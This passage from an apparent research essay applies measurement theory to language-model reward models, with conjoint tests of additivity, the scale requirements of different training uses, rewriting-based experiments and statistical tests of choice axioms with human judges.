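Leads are rarely equal, but a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest terms. If $d_i$ is the lead on attribute $i$, then on every prompt

$$\beta \min_i d_i \;\le\; \log\frac{P}{1-P} \;\le\; \beta \max_i d_i.$$

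A response that leads by between 0.01 and 0.03 on every attribute should therefore win between 73% and 95% of the time. One could check this by collecting many pairs with such leads and calculating how often people chose the leading response on each kind of prompt. No pair would need to be judged more than once.

The verbosity correction can make the log-odds depend on the prompt. If $\lambda_v = 1$, corrected verbosity is always zero, so no response can lead on it. For a lead of $\Delta$ on all the other attributes, the log-odds are then $\beta\Delta\,(1 - g_v(p))$. This variation is predictable because anyone can read $g_v(p)$ from the released model.

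The prediction also depends on the units of the ratings. If we double all the safety scores, we must halve the safety weights to keep the rewards the same, and the weights then no longer sum to 1. In the example about picking locks, safety had a weight of 0.1 on $p$ and 0.7 on $q$, so the new sums are 0.95 and 0.65. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 again would require a different $\beta$ for each prompt. A change of units can therefore affect which choice probabilities the model can fit, even when it doesn't affect the order of responses.

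If people's choices contradict the prediction, the most likely reason is that they agree more on some prompts than on others. A gate with one $\beta$ can partly adapt to this by giving weight to an attribute on which the available responses hardly differ, which lowers the model's confidence, as it can also do through corrected verbosity. For example, all answers to a request for a cake recipe may be equally safe, so a large safety weight on that prompt may reflect disagreement among raters rather than concern for safety.

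### Which uses need which scale

Whether missing information matters depends on the use. Skalse and colleagues give a general criterion: a kind of data is sufficient for a use if all the rewards that fit the data equally well would lead to the same result. For the uses that developers make of reward models, this gives:

| Use | What the rewards must get right | What can change freely for each prompt |
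|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of $n$ responses | Order within the prompt | Any increasing transformation |
| Training on rewards normalized within each prompt's group | Ratios of differences within the prompt | Zero and unit |
| Training on rewards averaged over prompts | Differences, in comparable units on all prompts | Zero |
| Selecting responses from a pool of many prompts | Order across prompts | Nothing |
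| Training on an exponential utility | Differences, unit and relative zeros | Nothing |

Picking the best of $n$ responses requires the least from a reward scale. Sun and colleagues showed this with a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it was chosen or rejected. Its output reflects a response's odds of winning against a random opponent, so its intervals differ from those of a Bradley-Terry reward. It still picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry model in most of their tests, although the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

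Reinforcement learning needs more, because it averages. The usual objective, as Dorka states it, is the expected reward over prompts and responses, minus a penalty for departing from the original language model. A constant $c(p)$ has no effect on what is best, since the language model doesn't choose its prompts. The unit does. If we double all rewards on $p$, an improvement there counts twice as much against an improvement on $q$, and twice as much against the penalty. When the penalty has weight $\eta$, the ideal trained model multiplies the original odds of producing $y$ instead of $y'$ by

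$$e^{(R(p,y) - R(p,y'))/\eta}.$$

With a reward difference of 0.08 and $\eta = 0.05$, the factor is about 5, and doubling the unit raises it to about 25. Log-odds provide a common unit across prompts if raters are equally noisy on all of them, and ratings do if raters use the form the same way on every prompt.

Many developers avoid the question by normalizing. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a common method that samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

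$$A_j = \frac{R(p,y_j) - \mu(p)}{\sigma(p) + \varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Rewards of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70 on one prompt and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on another both become about −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. This removes the zero and the unit, including any overall loss of confidence that the gate introduced. Only the ratio of the differences within the group remains, so the rewards still need to form an interval scale on each prompt. A group of nearly identical answers therefore has as much influence on training as a group with large differences, even if the small differences are mostly noise.

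For cautious training with QRM, Dorka replaces each value $r$ in the predicted reward distribution with $-e^{-\rho r}$ before averaging, where a larger $\rho$ puts more emphasis on bad outcomes. Suppose response A is certain to be worth 0.5, while response B is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.8. With $\rho = 1$, the expected utilities are −0.607 for A and −0.595 for B, so B wins. If we multiply the original values by 10 and keep $\rho = 1$, the expected utilities are −0.007 for A and −0.025 for B, so A wins. The degree of caution that a given $\rho$ expresses therefore depends on the unit of reward.

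The exponential also makes the constants matter again, because lowering all values on a prompt by $c$ multiplies every utility there by $e^{\rho c}$. With $\rho = 4$, a prompt whose values are all 0.5 lower than another's has utility differences 7.4 times as large, so training concentrates on it. That would be sensible if its answers really were worse, but with a gate, the values may be lower only because the weight has moved to an attribute whose scores are typically low.

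### Shares of a score

An interval scale has no natural zero, so statements about an attribute's share of the total, such as "this reward is 80% due to helpfulness", have no meaning on it. Suppose helpfulness and clarity have equal weights and an answer scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on clarity, so that helpfulness provides 80% of the total. If we subtract 0.6 from every response's helpfulness score, all the rankings stay the same, but this answer now scores 0.2 on both attributes and helpfulness's share is 50%. If we subtract 0.9 instead, the scores are −0.1 and 0.2, and the share is −100%.

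Percentage shares of a reward depend on where the rating scale starts. This affects the example Wang, Xiong and colleagues use to explain the benefits of their approach, in which 40% of a reward comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. It also affects a more recent claim in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, where Wang, Wu and colleagues describe each attribute score $s_k$ as contributing exactly $s_k/5$ to the reward. The arithmetic is correct, but the scores run from 1 to 5, so an answer with the lowest possible score on an attribute still gets 0.2 from it. An answer with one 5 and four 1s has a reward of 1.8, and 56% of that comes from the best attribute. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 4, all of the reward would come from that attribute.

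With a gate, moving an attribute's zero affects more than the shares. If the weights are fixed, subtracting 0.6 from every helpfulness score lowers all rewards equally. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 on prompt $p$ and 0.2 on prompt $q$, the same subtraction lowers rewards by 0.48 on $p$ and 0.12 on $q$. The rankings within each prompt stay the same, but a selection from a pool of responses to both prompts could change.

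Shares of a difference between two responses are more robust. Suppose a second answer to the same prompt scores 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.1 on clarity. The first answer leads by 0.3 and 0.1, so with equal weights, helpfulness provides 75% of its lead. Subtracting 0.6 from both helpfulness scores leaves the helpfulness lead at 0.3, so the share doesn't change. Changing the unit doesn't change it either, as long as the weight changes to match. We can therefore say how much of a reward is due to helpfulness only in comparison with another response. The comparison can also be an average of several responses, but the shares then depend on which responses are included.

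Percentages work badly when the attributes favour different responses. In the tax example, correctness contributed 0.24 to $A$'s lead on $p$ and brevity contributed −0.12, so their shares of the lead are 200% and −100%. Log-odds are easier to read. With $\beta = 10$, correctness multiplies the odds of choosing $A$ by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, and brevity multiplies them by $e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.3, which together give odds of about 3.3 to 1. These factors stay the same under any change of zero, and they describe people's choices to the extent that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

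## Testing additivity within one prompt

Suppose we collect a few hundred responses to one prompt, record ArmoRM's reward and its 19 corrected attribute scores for each, and fit the reward as a weighted sum of the scores. The fit will be perfect because the model computes the reward as a weighted sum of those scores, and it would still be perfect if we replaced the trained readouts with random ones. The regression recovers the formula but doesn't show whether correctness and clarity, as a reader would judge them, contribute separately to the reward.

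A real test needs attribute levels that come from outside the model. One option is to sort existing responses into a table by human ratings, but responses that differ in one rating usually differ in other ways too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) compared two estimates of how strongly several leading reward models respond to an attribute. One was the difference in average reward between responses with and without the attribute, and the other came from editing the responses. The first estimate was much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness. Editing is therefore the better option, provided that each edit changes only the intended attributes.

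### Nine responses to one prompt

For example, an experimenter could use the prompt "How do I descale a kettle?" and vary two attributes, factual errors and padding. An answer can contain zero, one or two errors and zero, one or two sentences of padding, so the experimenter writes nine answers, one for each combination.

With these attributes, the experimenter can assemble the answers from parts. Two sentences each have a true and a false version, and two padding sentences can each be included or left out. All three answers with one error then contain the same error in the same words, and all three with one padding sentence contain the same padding. The padding must not repeat a false claim, because that would make the error worse.

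Using the same parts throughout helps because a side effect that is constant along a row or column of the table need not break additivity. If a false sentence is also clumsy, it is equally clumsy in all three answers that contain it. The order can then stay additive, although the row values measure errors and clumsiness together. Side effects that differ from cell to cell are a problem because they can create a violation of additivity or hide one.

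People should check the nine answers before the model ranks them. Raters who don't know which attributes the experimenter varied can score every answer on errors, padding and a few other qualities, such as tone and completeness. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) used a similar check. Crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the visit, such as the food or the noise, which turned 2,299 reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labelled each text on all four aspects studied. If a rewrite about the food also changed what readers concluded about the service, the service labels would change too.

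The reward model then scores the nine answers. If the error levels have the same order in every column and the padding levels have the same order in every row, independence holds and we can test double cancellation.

### A ranking that no sum can produce

Suppose the rewards are:

| | x: two padding sentences | y: one padding sentence | z: no padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: two errors | 1 | 4 | 5 |
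| b: one error | 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| c: no error | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Rewards rise down every column and along every row, so independence holds. Write $ay$ for the reward in row $a$ and column $y$, and likewise for the other cells. Since $ay = 4$ is greater than $bx = 3$, removing the first padding sentence raises the reward more than correcting the first error. Since $bz = 8$ is greater than $cy = 7$, removing the second padding sentence raises it more than correcting the second error. If the rewards were additive, removing both sentences would then raise the reward more than correcting both errors, but $az = 5$ is less than $cx = 6$.

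We can put the test in a single equation. If every reward were a row value plus a column value, then

$$(ay - bx) + (bz - cy) + (cx - az) = 0,$$

because each row and each column appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The three differences therefore can't all be positive, and they can't all be negative. In the table, each of them is 1.

Relabelling the rewards can't change the result, because any numbers in the same order give the same three signs. This makes the test more lenient than the usual statistical test for an interaction, which checks whether the reward numbers themselves are additive. If the three differences were 1, 1 and −1.5, their sum would not be zero, but some other set of numbers in the same order would be additive.

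With a gated model, we can also trace a violation to particular attribute scores. The left side of the equation is linear in the rewards, so it is a sum with one term per attribute score, each equal to the gate's weight times the same expression computed from that score. If most of the total of 3 came from the correctness score, for example, the effect of errors on that score would depend on padding. We can use the model's own scores for this as long as the row and column levels were set independently of them.

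The experimenter could have worded each answer differently. In the table, each of the three comparisons has a margin of 1, so the violation remains under any rewording that moves each reward by less than 0.5. To measure how much wording affects the reward, the experimenter can write several versions of each answer with the same errors and the same amount of padding. If rewards vary by several points between versions of the same answer, one table with margins of 1 is very weak evidence of a violation.

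### How much one table can show

Passing the test is weak evidence even if the edits are perfect. To see how weak, count the strict orders of the nine cells that rise along every row and down every column. A standard result in combinatorics, the hook length formula, gives the number. For each cell, count the cell itself, the cells to its right and the cells below it, then divide 9! by the product of these counts:

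$$\frac{9!}{5 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = \frac{362{,}880}{8{,}640} = 42.$$

How many of the 42 violate double cancellation in the same way as the example? The violation requires $bx < ay$, $az < cx$ and $cy < bz$. Together with the order of the rows and columns, these comparisons fix almost everything:

$$ax < bx < ay < az < cx < cy < bz < cz.$$

Only $by$ remains to be placed. It must lie above $ay$ and below $cy$, which leaves three possible positions and so three orders. Reversing all three comparisons gives another three, for a total of 6. Mallows and Vanderbei (2015) report in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?* that the other 36 orders all have an additive representation. A ranking that was random apart from having consistent rows and columns would therefore pass 86% of the time.

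Independence is much harder to satisfy by chance. The rows can come in any of 6 orders and so can the columns. Each of these 36 combinations allows 42 rankings, so 1,512 rankings satisfy independence, or one in 240 of the strict rankings of nine answers. But an experimenter who picks attributes where one direction is obviously better, such as fewer errors, already expects independence to hold.

Larger tables test additivity more severely, as Mallows and Vanderbei's counts show:

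| Levels | Orders with consistent rows and columns | Additive orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 42 | 36 | 86% |
| 3 × 4 | 462 | 295 | 64% |
| 3 × 5 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% |
| 3 × 6 | 87,516 | 23,580 | 27% |
| 4 × 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% |

They also prove that if one attribute has only two levels, every order with consistent rows and columns is additive, however many levels the other has. An experiment that compares answers with and without an error can therefore test independence, but no further condition for additivity. In *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux*, Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023) prove that the share of these orders that are additive tends to zero as tables with at least three rows and three columns grow.

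Adding levels is therefore more efficient than repeating small tables. Random rankings with consistent rows and columns would pass all twenty of a set of separate 3 × 3 tests about 5% of the time, and those tests need 180 answers. They would pass all three of a set of 4 × 4 tests about 2% of the time, with only 48 answers.

Checking only double cancellation misses some failures of additivity in a 4 × 4 table. Of the 17,364 orders that are not additive, 16,432 contain a 3 × 3 table that violates double cancellation. The remaining 932 violate only a longer condition with four comparisons. With three rows and six columns, 40 orders violate only conditions with six comparisons. Linear programming, which Mallows and Vanderbei used for their counts, detects all of these failures and runs almost instantly on a laptop for 16 answers.

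These percentages describe random rankings, whereas a real reward model that isn't additive may come close to it. Whether a table reveals the failure then depends on the levels. Recall the response-reading gate that gave safety a weight of 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5 as safety rose from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1. With helpfulness at 0, 0.2 and 0.3, it violated double cancellation. With helpfulness at 0, 0.5 and 1, its rewards are:

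| | Helpfulness 0 | Helpfulness 0.5 | Helpfulness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Safety 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Safety 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

This table passes because the steps in helpfulness are now so large that the more helpful response wins all three relevant comparisons. An experimenter should therefore run a small pilot first to choose levels that make the trade-offs close.

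### Adding a third attribute

Adding a third attribute, such as a dense, ordinary or clear layout, gives 27 answers. For errors and padding to be jointly independent of layout, their nine combinations must have the same order in all three layouts. Most of the information comes from trade-offs, which are pairs of combinations where each is better on a different attribute. A 3 × 3 table contains nine trade-offs, one for each choice of two rows and two columns. The three pairs of attributes therefore give 27 trade-offs, each tested at all three levels of the remaining attribute.

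A smaller version uses two levels per attribute and eight answers. Each pair of attributes then has one trade-off, whose result should be the same at both levels of the third attribute. For example, if an answer with padding and no error beats one with an error and no padding in a clear layout, it should also win in a dense one. Eight answers give three such checks, so this is a low-effort first step before writing 27.

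Independence of this kind would make a separate test of double cancellation unnecessary if the attributes had rich enough levels. Three levels per attribute don't guarantee this, so it makes sense to also run the linear program on all 27 answers. The program now has nine unknown values, one for each level of each attribute.

### How hard it is to change only one attribute

Errors and padding are convenient because an experimenter can swap whole sentences. Clarity runs through an entire text, and changing it usually means rewriting everything. The experiment in which Wang, Wu and colleagues deliberately worsened responses gives an idea of the difficulty. They took 200 good responses and had a language model edit each one in five ways, with each edit aimed at one of the model's five attributes. Human reviewers then checked and corrected the edits so that each mainly harmed its target. The 4-billion-parameter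 version of *Multi-Head ProbeRM* scored the responses before and after. The average drops, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Target of the edit | Accuracy score | Compliance score | Clarity score | Coverage score | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Compliance | 0.332 | 0.633 | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.578 |
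| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.174 |

Besides falling most in every row, the targeted score fell in at least 87.5% of the individual responses, and in all 200 for clarity and fidelity. The scores therefore distinguish the attributes, but the edits changed the other scores far too much for a conjoint test. Making responses less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.929 and the compliance score by 0.858, which is more than the compliance edits lowered it. The clarity edits also lowered the accuracy score four times as much as the accuracy edits did. Since the reward is the mean of the five scores, the clarity score accounted for only about a quarter of the drop in reward from the clarity edits.

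This spillover may have occurred because the edited texts followed the instructions less well, or because the compliance readout responds to unclear writing even when a text does everything the user asked. The first explanation is plausible because compliance includes obeying constraints on structure and formatting, and clarity includes logical order and readable formatting, so a muddled layout can count against both. To separate the two explanations, independent raters would need to score every edited text on all five attributes, as the crowdworkers did for the restaurant reviews.

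A test of additivity can still work when spillover is large. If each clarity edit lowered compliance by the same amount at every level of accuracy, the order could still be additive, with a scale that measured clarity and compliance together. We can't tell from the experiment whether the spillover is constant in this way, because each edit started from the original response, so no response was both less accurate and less clear.

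### What rewriting studies add

Reber and colleagues partly corrected for unwanted changes by comparing two rewrites of a text instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. When they asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, it nearly always corrected typing errors too. One of their tests used film reviews and an attribute that should not matter, whether the review begins with a vowel. A review that began with "It" and was full of typing errors had a reward of −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", the reward was −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that the vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with "It", the reward stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite had typing errors, so comparing them gives the right answer, that the vowel has no effect.

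ArmoRM is also sensitive to such changes. When Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of a set of responses and then reversed it back, the distribution of ArmoRM's rewards did not return to where it started. An experimenter who uses a language model to write the nine answers should therefore rewrite all nine, including the one whose levels match the original. This costs little, since Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 reviews twice for about 60 dollars.

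The proof that double rewriting gives the right average effect assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of everything else. Using the method to prepare a test of additivity therefore already assumes some additivity. The test isn't circular, because the assumption allows the two attributes under study to interact in any way. But an interaction between errors and an unnoticed change in fluency could still look like an interaction between errors and padding.

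Their results also contain a hint that rewards are not additive. They distinguish between the average effect of removing an attribute from responses that have it and the average effect of adding it to responses that lack it, and note that the two can differ substantially. If the attribute always added the same amount to the reward, the two effects would be equal. However, the averages cover many prompts, so an attribute whose weight varies with the prompt could produce the same difference even if rewards were additive within each prompt.

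*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing independence, because it edits two responses to the same prompt. It trains a language model to suggest which behaviours a reward model favours, such as giving a concrete example. It then adds the behaviour to the lower-reward response and removes it from the higher-reward one. In the most successful setting, 65% of additions raised the reward, 59% of removals lowered it, and 48% of the suggested behaviours passed both checks, so about 27% of the behaviours worked in one direction only.

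If the edits were clean and independence held, a behaviour that improved one response should improve the other. A change of weights between prompts can't explain the discrepancy, but unclean edits can, and so can differences in degree, because the two responses may not have started and ended at the same levels of the behaviour. The 27% is best read as how often all these problems together would disturb a test of independence.

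Rewriting is also used to train reward models. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model improve or worsen one quality of an answer at a time, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. They call perfect edits intractable and accept that an edit to clarity, for example, may also change other features such as length. To compensate, they also pair the two answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to treat them as tied. Their method raised accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. Imperfect edits can evidently be good enough for training, where errors may average out over many pairs, but a conjoint test may depend on a single comparison between two cells.

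Their procedure keeps only the edited pairs on which an earlier reward model is uncertain or wrong. A similar step would be harmful in a test of additivity, because choosing answers by the rewards of the model under test could itself produce or remove violations.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied double rewriting to five features, including length and jargon. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature, but the judges said which response they preferred, not whether the edit changed only the intended feature. In one of their examples, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version should only be wordier, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A reward model might therefore favour it for the new information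 or the more technical language rather than for its length.

Automatic checks can catch the crudest failures, but people still have to read the nine answers. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models rely less on surface cues, discards an edited response if it is identical to the original or, by default, shares less than 55% of its tokens with it. In structured domains, it also requires the edit to keep every number. Inserting "not" into an instruction would pass these checks but reverse the instruction's meaning. The rule about numbers would also reject a deliberate factual error in a date or quantity.

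### Tests of choice axioms on language models

No one appears to have published a test of double cancellation, or of independence for pairs of attributes, on a reward model or a language model. The existing tests come mostly from economics and examine other conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes studies of revealed preference, which test whether a language model's choices under different budgets could all come from one utility function, additive or not. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests a condition called independence, but it differs from the one in conjoint measurement. It requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery.

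The study closest to a conjoint test is *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Buchanan and Foster (2026). They had twelve language models choose between investments, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and checked six axioms. The models did almost perfectly on transitivity and on monotonicity, which requires preferring a higher return at equal risk and a lower risk at equal return. A model that always satisfies monotonicity orders the levels of each attribute the same way at every level of the other, so it also satisfies independence for each attribute alone.

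The models did worse when only the presentation changed. Moving an option to another position in the menu could change the value the model gave it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the first two. A reward model that scores one response at a time avoids both problems, but anyone running a conjoint test on a language model that compares responses directly would have to vary the positions of the responses.

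To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume a quadratic utility of return and risk. A conjoint test would instead check whether any sum of a function of return and a function of risk could reproduce the choices. Their method lets them set both attributes exactly, so they don't have to rewrite texts or worry that changing one attribute will alter the other. Crossing four levels of return with four levels of risk would give 16 investments, enough for a 4 × 4 test on each model.

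## Testing across prompts and with people as judges

An experimenter can test whether two prompts share attribute scales by marking off equal steps of an attribute on one prompt and checking whether they are still equal on the other. This procedure tests the interlocking condition for both reward models and people, but people don't always repeat their choices, so each comparison takes many human judgments.

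### Carrying equal steps to a second prompt

Let prompt $p$ be "How do I descale a kettle?" and let $q$ be the same question from a user who adds that guests arrive in ten minutes. The same answers can then serve both prompts. Write $(k,n)$ for an answer with $k$ factual errors and $n$ sentences of padding. On $p$, the experimenter pads the correct answer until it ties with the unpadded answer that has one error. Suppose this takes four sentences, and that the second error also does as much harm as those four sentences:

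$$(0,4) \sim_p (1,0) \quad\text{and}\quad (1,4) \sim_p (2,0).$$

The two errors therefore do equal harm on $p$. The user on $q$ is in a hurry, so perhaps two sentences of padding are now as bad as the first error. What matters then is how $(1,2)$ compares with $(2,0)$:

| Result on $q$ | What it points to |
|---|---|
| $(0,4) \sim (1,0)$ and $(1,4) \sim (2,0)$, as on $p$ | Same scales and same weights, at least for these levels |
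| $(0,2) \sim (1,0)$ and $(1,2) \sim (2,0)$ | Same scale for errors, different weights |
| $(0,2) \sim (1,0)$, but $(1,2)$ and $(2,0)$ do not tie | Different scales for errors |
| Independence or double cancellation fails | No additive representation on $q$ |

The experimenter should rule out the last result before considering the others. If padding is more annoying in an answer that already contains an error, the steps can look unequal on $q$ even though $q$ has no additive scale. The third result is also ambiguous, because a change in the rule for combining attributes can produce it, as happened when people rated bets and then priced them. A second run, with errors as the ruler, checks whether the prompts share a scale for padding.

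Padding comes in whole sentences, so exact ties will be rare, but the experimenter can apply linear programming to the inequalities instead. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the values of errors and padding on $p$. If the prompts share both scales, then for some positive number $\rho$ the sum $f_1 + f_2$ reproduces the order on $p$ and $f_1 + \rho f_2$ reproduces the order on $q$. For any fixed $\rho$ this is a linear program, so the experimenter can try a fine grid of values. A solution at $\rho = 1$ means that fixed additivity is possible, and solutions only at other values mean that the weights changed. If no $\rho$ works but each prompt has a solution on its own, the scales differ.

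Small tables often can't reveal a difference between scales. A 3 × 3 table has 36 additive orders once we fix which direction is better on each attribute. Of these, 12 imply that the first error does more harm than the second, 12 imply the opposite, and 12 leave it open. The same split holds for padding, whatever the order implies about errors. If the orders on $p$ and $q$ were two of these 36 picked at random, they would contradict each other about errors with a probability of 2/9, and about at least one attribute with a probability of

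$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^2 \approx 40\%.$$

The interlocking condition would therefore hold by chance in 60% of cases. The linear program detects some of these cases because it also compares the ratio of the error steps with the ratio of the padding steps. Adding more levels helps further.

It makes sense to run the procedure on both a reward model and people, using the same answers. If the two errors do equal harm on both prompts for people but not for the model, the model's readouts have probably distorted a scale that people share.

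### What counts as the same level

Using the same texts on both prompts keeps the levels textually identical, but a sentence's role can still change with the prompt. A sentence on how limescale forms is padding for the user with guests on the way, but a curious user may welcome it. If only one of the padding sentences changes its role, the steps in padding become unequal and the prompts no longer share a padding scale.

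No single text can answer both a question about kettles and one about tax, so the experimenter has to match levels by description, such as "one false statement". But false statements differ in seriousness. If every error in the tax answers is three times as serious as its counterpart in the kettle answers, only the weight changes, which does no harm. But if the first tax error is a misspelt form number and the second would lead to a fine, the steps on that prompt will be unequal for a reason unrelated to people's scales. Repeating the test with several sets of errors would show whether the result depends on which errors were chosen.

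Matching levels by their average ratings is risky because a rating can depend on what else is being judged. In their experiment on rating and pricing bets, Mellers and colleagues also found that surrounding the bets with mostly poor or mostly good ones changed the spacing of people's judgments but hardly affected their order. An answer rated 3 among bad answers to $p$ may therefore not be at the same level as one rated 3 among good answers to $q$. Matching levels by the number of errors or sentences avoids this problem.

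### One prompt or a class of prompts

Developers usually care about a class of prompts, such as medical questions, and it is tempting to treat the class as a single context and pool the choices. This is safe if the weights are the same throughout the class. If they aren't, the pooled choices may not have any order, even when every prompt does. Consider three responses with these scores:

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
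|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose there are three prompts, and each gives all the weight to a different attribute. The responses rank A, B, C under the first prompt, B, C, A under the second, and C, A, B under the third. Each order is additive. But A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. An experimenter who pooled the choices would find a cycle and might conclude that people's preferences are incoherent.

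Averaging rewards does not cause this problem. If the attribute scores don't depend on the prompt, the average reward over $m$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} R(p,y) = \sum_i \bar g_i\, r_i(y),$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the average weight of attribute $i$. This is a weighted sum with fixed weights. In the example, all three responses have an average reward of 2 and tie.

Preference data record choices, however, so pooling them across prompts averages probabilities. On the three prompts, A's reward minus B's is 1, −2 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, people choose A over B 73%, 12% and 73% of the time, which averages 52.7%. B against C and C against A give the same average. A single reward for each response can't produce these averages, because the three log-odds around the cycle would have to sum to zero, and here they sum to about 0.33. If all the reward differences were ten times as large,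 each average would be close to 67%.

The experimenter should therefore test each prompt separately and pool only prompts with similar exchange rates. The same applies to people, since three judges who each care about a different attribute would produce the same cycle on a single prompt.

### When judges are inconsistent

A person who prefers A to B may still sometimes pick B, so testing an axiom on that person requires repeated choices and an assumption about the source of the inconsistency. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018), in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*, distinguish two possibilities. The judge may have one fixed preference order and make occasional errors, perhaps in at most 20% of choices. Or the order itself may vary between occasions, so that the choice probabilities are a mixture over several orders.

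A mixture of orders can explain the cycle from pooling, but one order with at most 20% slips cannot. With large reward differences, all three majorities are about 67%, whereas one order with such slips would make every probability at least 80% or at most 20%. An equal mixture of the three prompts' orders fits the majorities perfectly. Tversky's 1969 article on cyclic preferences used a condition called weak stochastic transitivity: if people choose $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ more than half the time, they should also choose $x$ over $z$ more than half the time. He held that inconsistency alone cannot explain violations, which is right if inconsistency means slips from one order, but a mixture of consistent orders can also violate the condition.

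Double cancellation also becomes a constraint on probabilities. In the 3 × 3 table of kettle answers, a violation required $ay \succ bx$, $bz \succ cy$ and $cx \succ az$, or the reverse of all three. Let $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ be the probabilities that a judge makes these three choices. If the judge has one additive order and slips less than half the time, the three probabilities can't all be above 50% or all below it. If the judge has a mixture of additive orders, the only requirement is

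$$1 \le P_1 + P_2 + P_3 \le 2,$$

because each additive order agrees with at least one of the three choices and at most two.

As Heck and Davis-Stober explain, the usual theory of likelihood-ratio tests doesn't apply to inequalities like these. A Bayesian alternative puts a prior distribution on all the probabilities and compares how much of the prior and how much of the posterior satisfies the constraint. Suppose a judge makes each of the three choices 14 times out of 20, and that every value of each probability was equally likely beforehand. The probability that double cancellation is violated under a single order then rises from 25% to 89%. The odds of a violation go from 1:3 to about 8:1, an increase by a factor of about 24. The same data count against a mixture of orders by a factor of only about 3.

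Models of whole sets of choices can require far more inequalities. Heck and Davis-Stober discuss one model of varying preferences that has 75,834, none of them redundant, and they provide software for such cases.

A simpler approach is to name the direction of the violation in advance and claim one only if every comparison differs from 50% in that direction at the 5% significance level. The interlocking condition needs four comparisons, two on each prompt. For an 80% chance of detecting a real violation, the approximate number of judgments is:

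| How often the judge picks the preferred answer | Double cancellation | Interlocking condition |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 per comparison, 105 in all | 40 per comparison, 160 in all |
| 60% | 250 per comparison, 750 in all | 275 per comparison, 1,100 in all |

These tests need close trade-offs, where people are least consistent. One person can't judge the same pair 250 times without remembering it. Spreading the judgments over many people brings back the pooling problem, unless a separate check shows that they have similar exchange rates. A reward model avoids these problems because one comparison per pair is enough.

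### Tests on exam results

Researchers in educational testing have faced the same statistical problem. They make a table with a row for each group of students with the same total score and a column for each exam question. Each cell contains the share of the group that answered the question correctly. The Rasch model, a standard model of such data, sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. If the model is correct, the true shares have an additive order.

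A table with three rows and 30 columns allows 4,060 tests of double cancellation (Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke, 2016, *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods*). Observed shares will fail some of these tests by chance. In 2001, George Karabatsos proposed a solution that treats the true share in each cell as unknown and gives zero prior probability to any table that violates the axioms. It then draws possible values for each cell in turn, within limits set by the neighbouring cells, and keeps or rejects them according to how well they fit the answers.

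Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, report that Karabatsos then applied his method to part of an older dataset on 490 people released on parole. The original analysis of those data had not allowed for chance. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, later corrected the method, which had imposed stricter conditions than additivity requires. Domingue's version randomly draws 3 × 3 tables, usually 5,000, and counts how often an observed share falls outside the range that the axioms make plausible. His simulations used 15,000 students and 45 questions. He also applied the method to a reading test designed to have equal intervals and found a violation rate more than twice that of simulated additive data of similar size.

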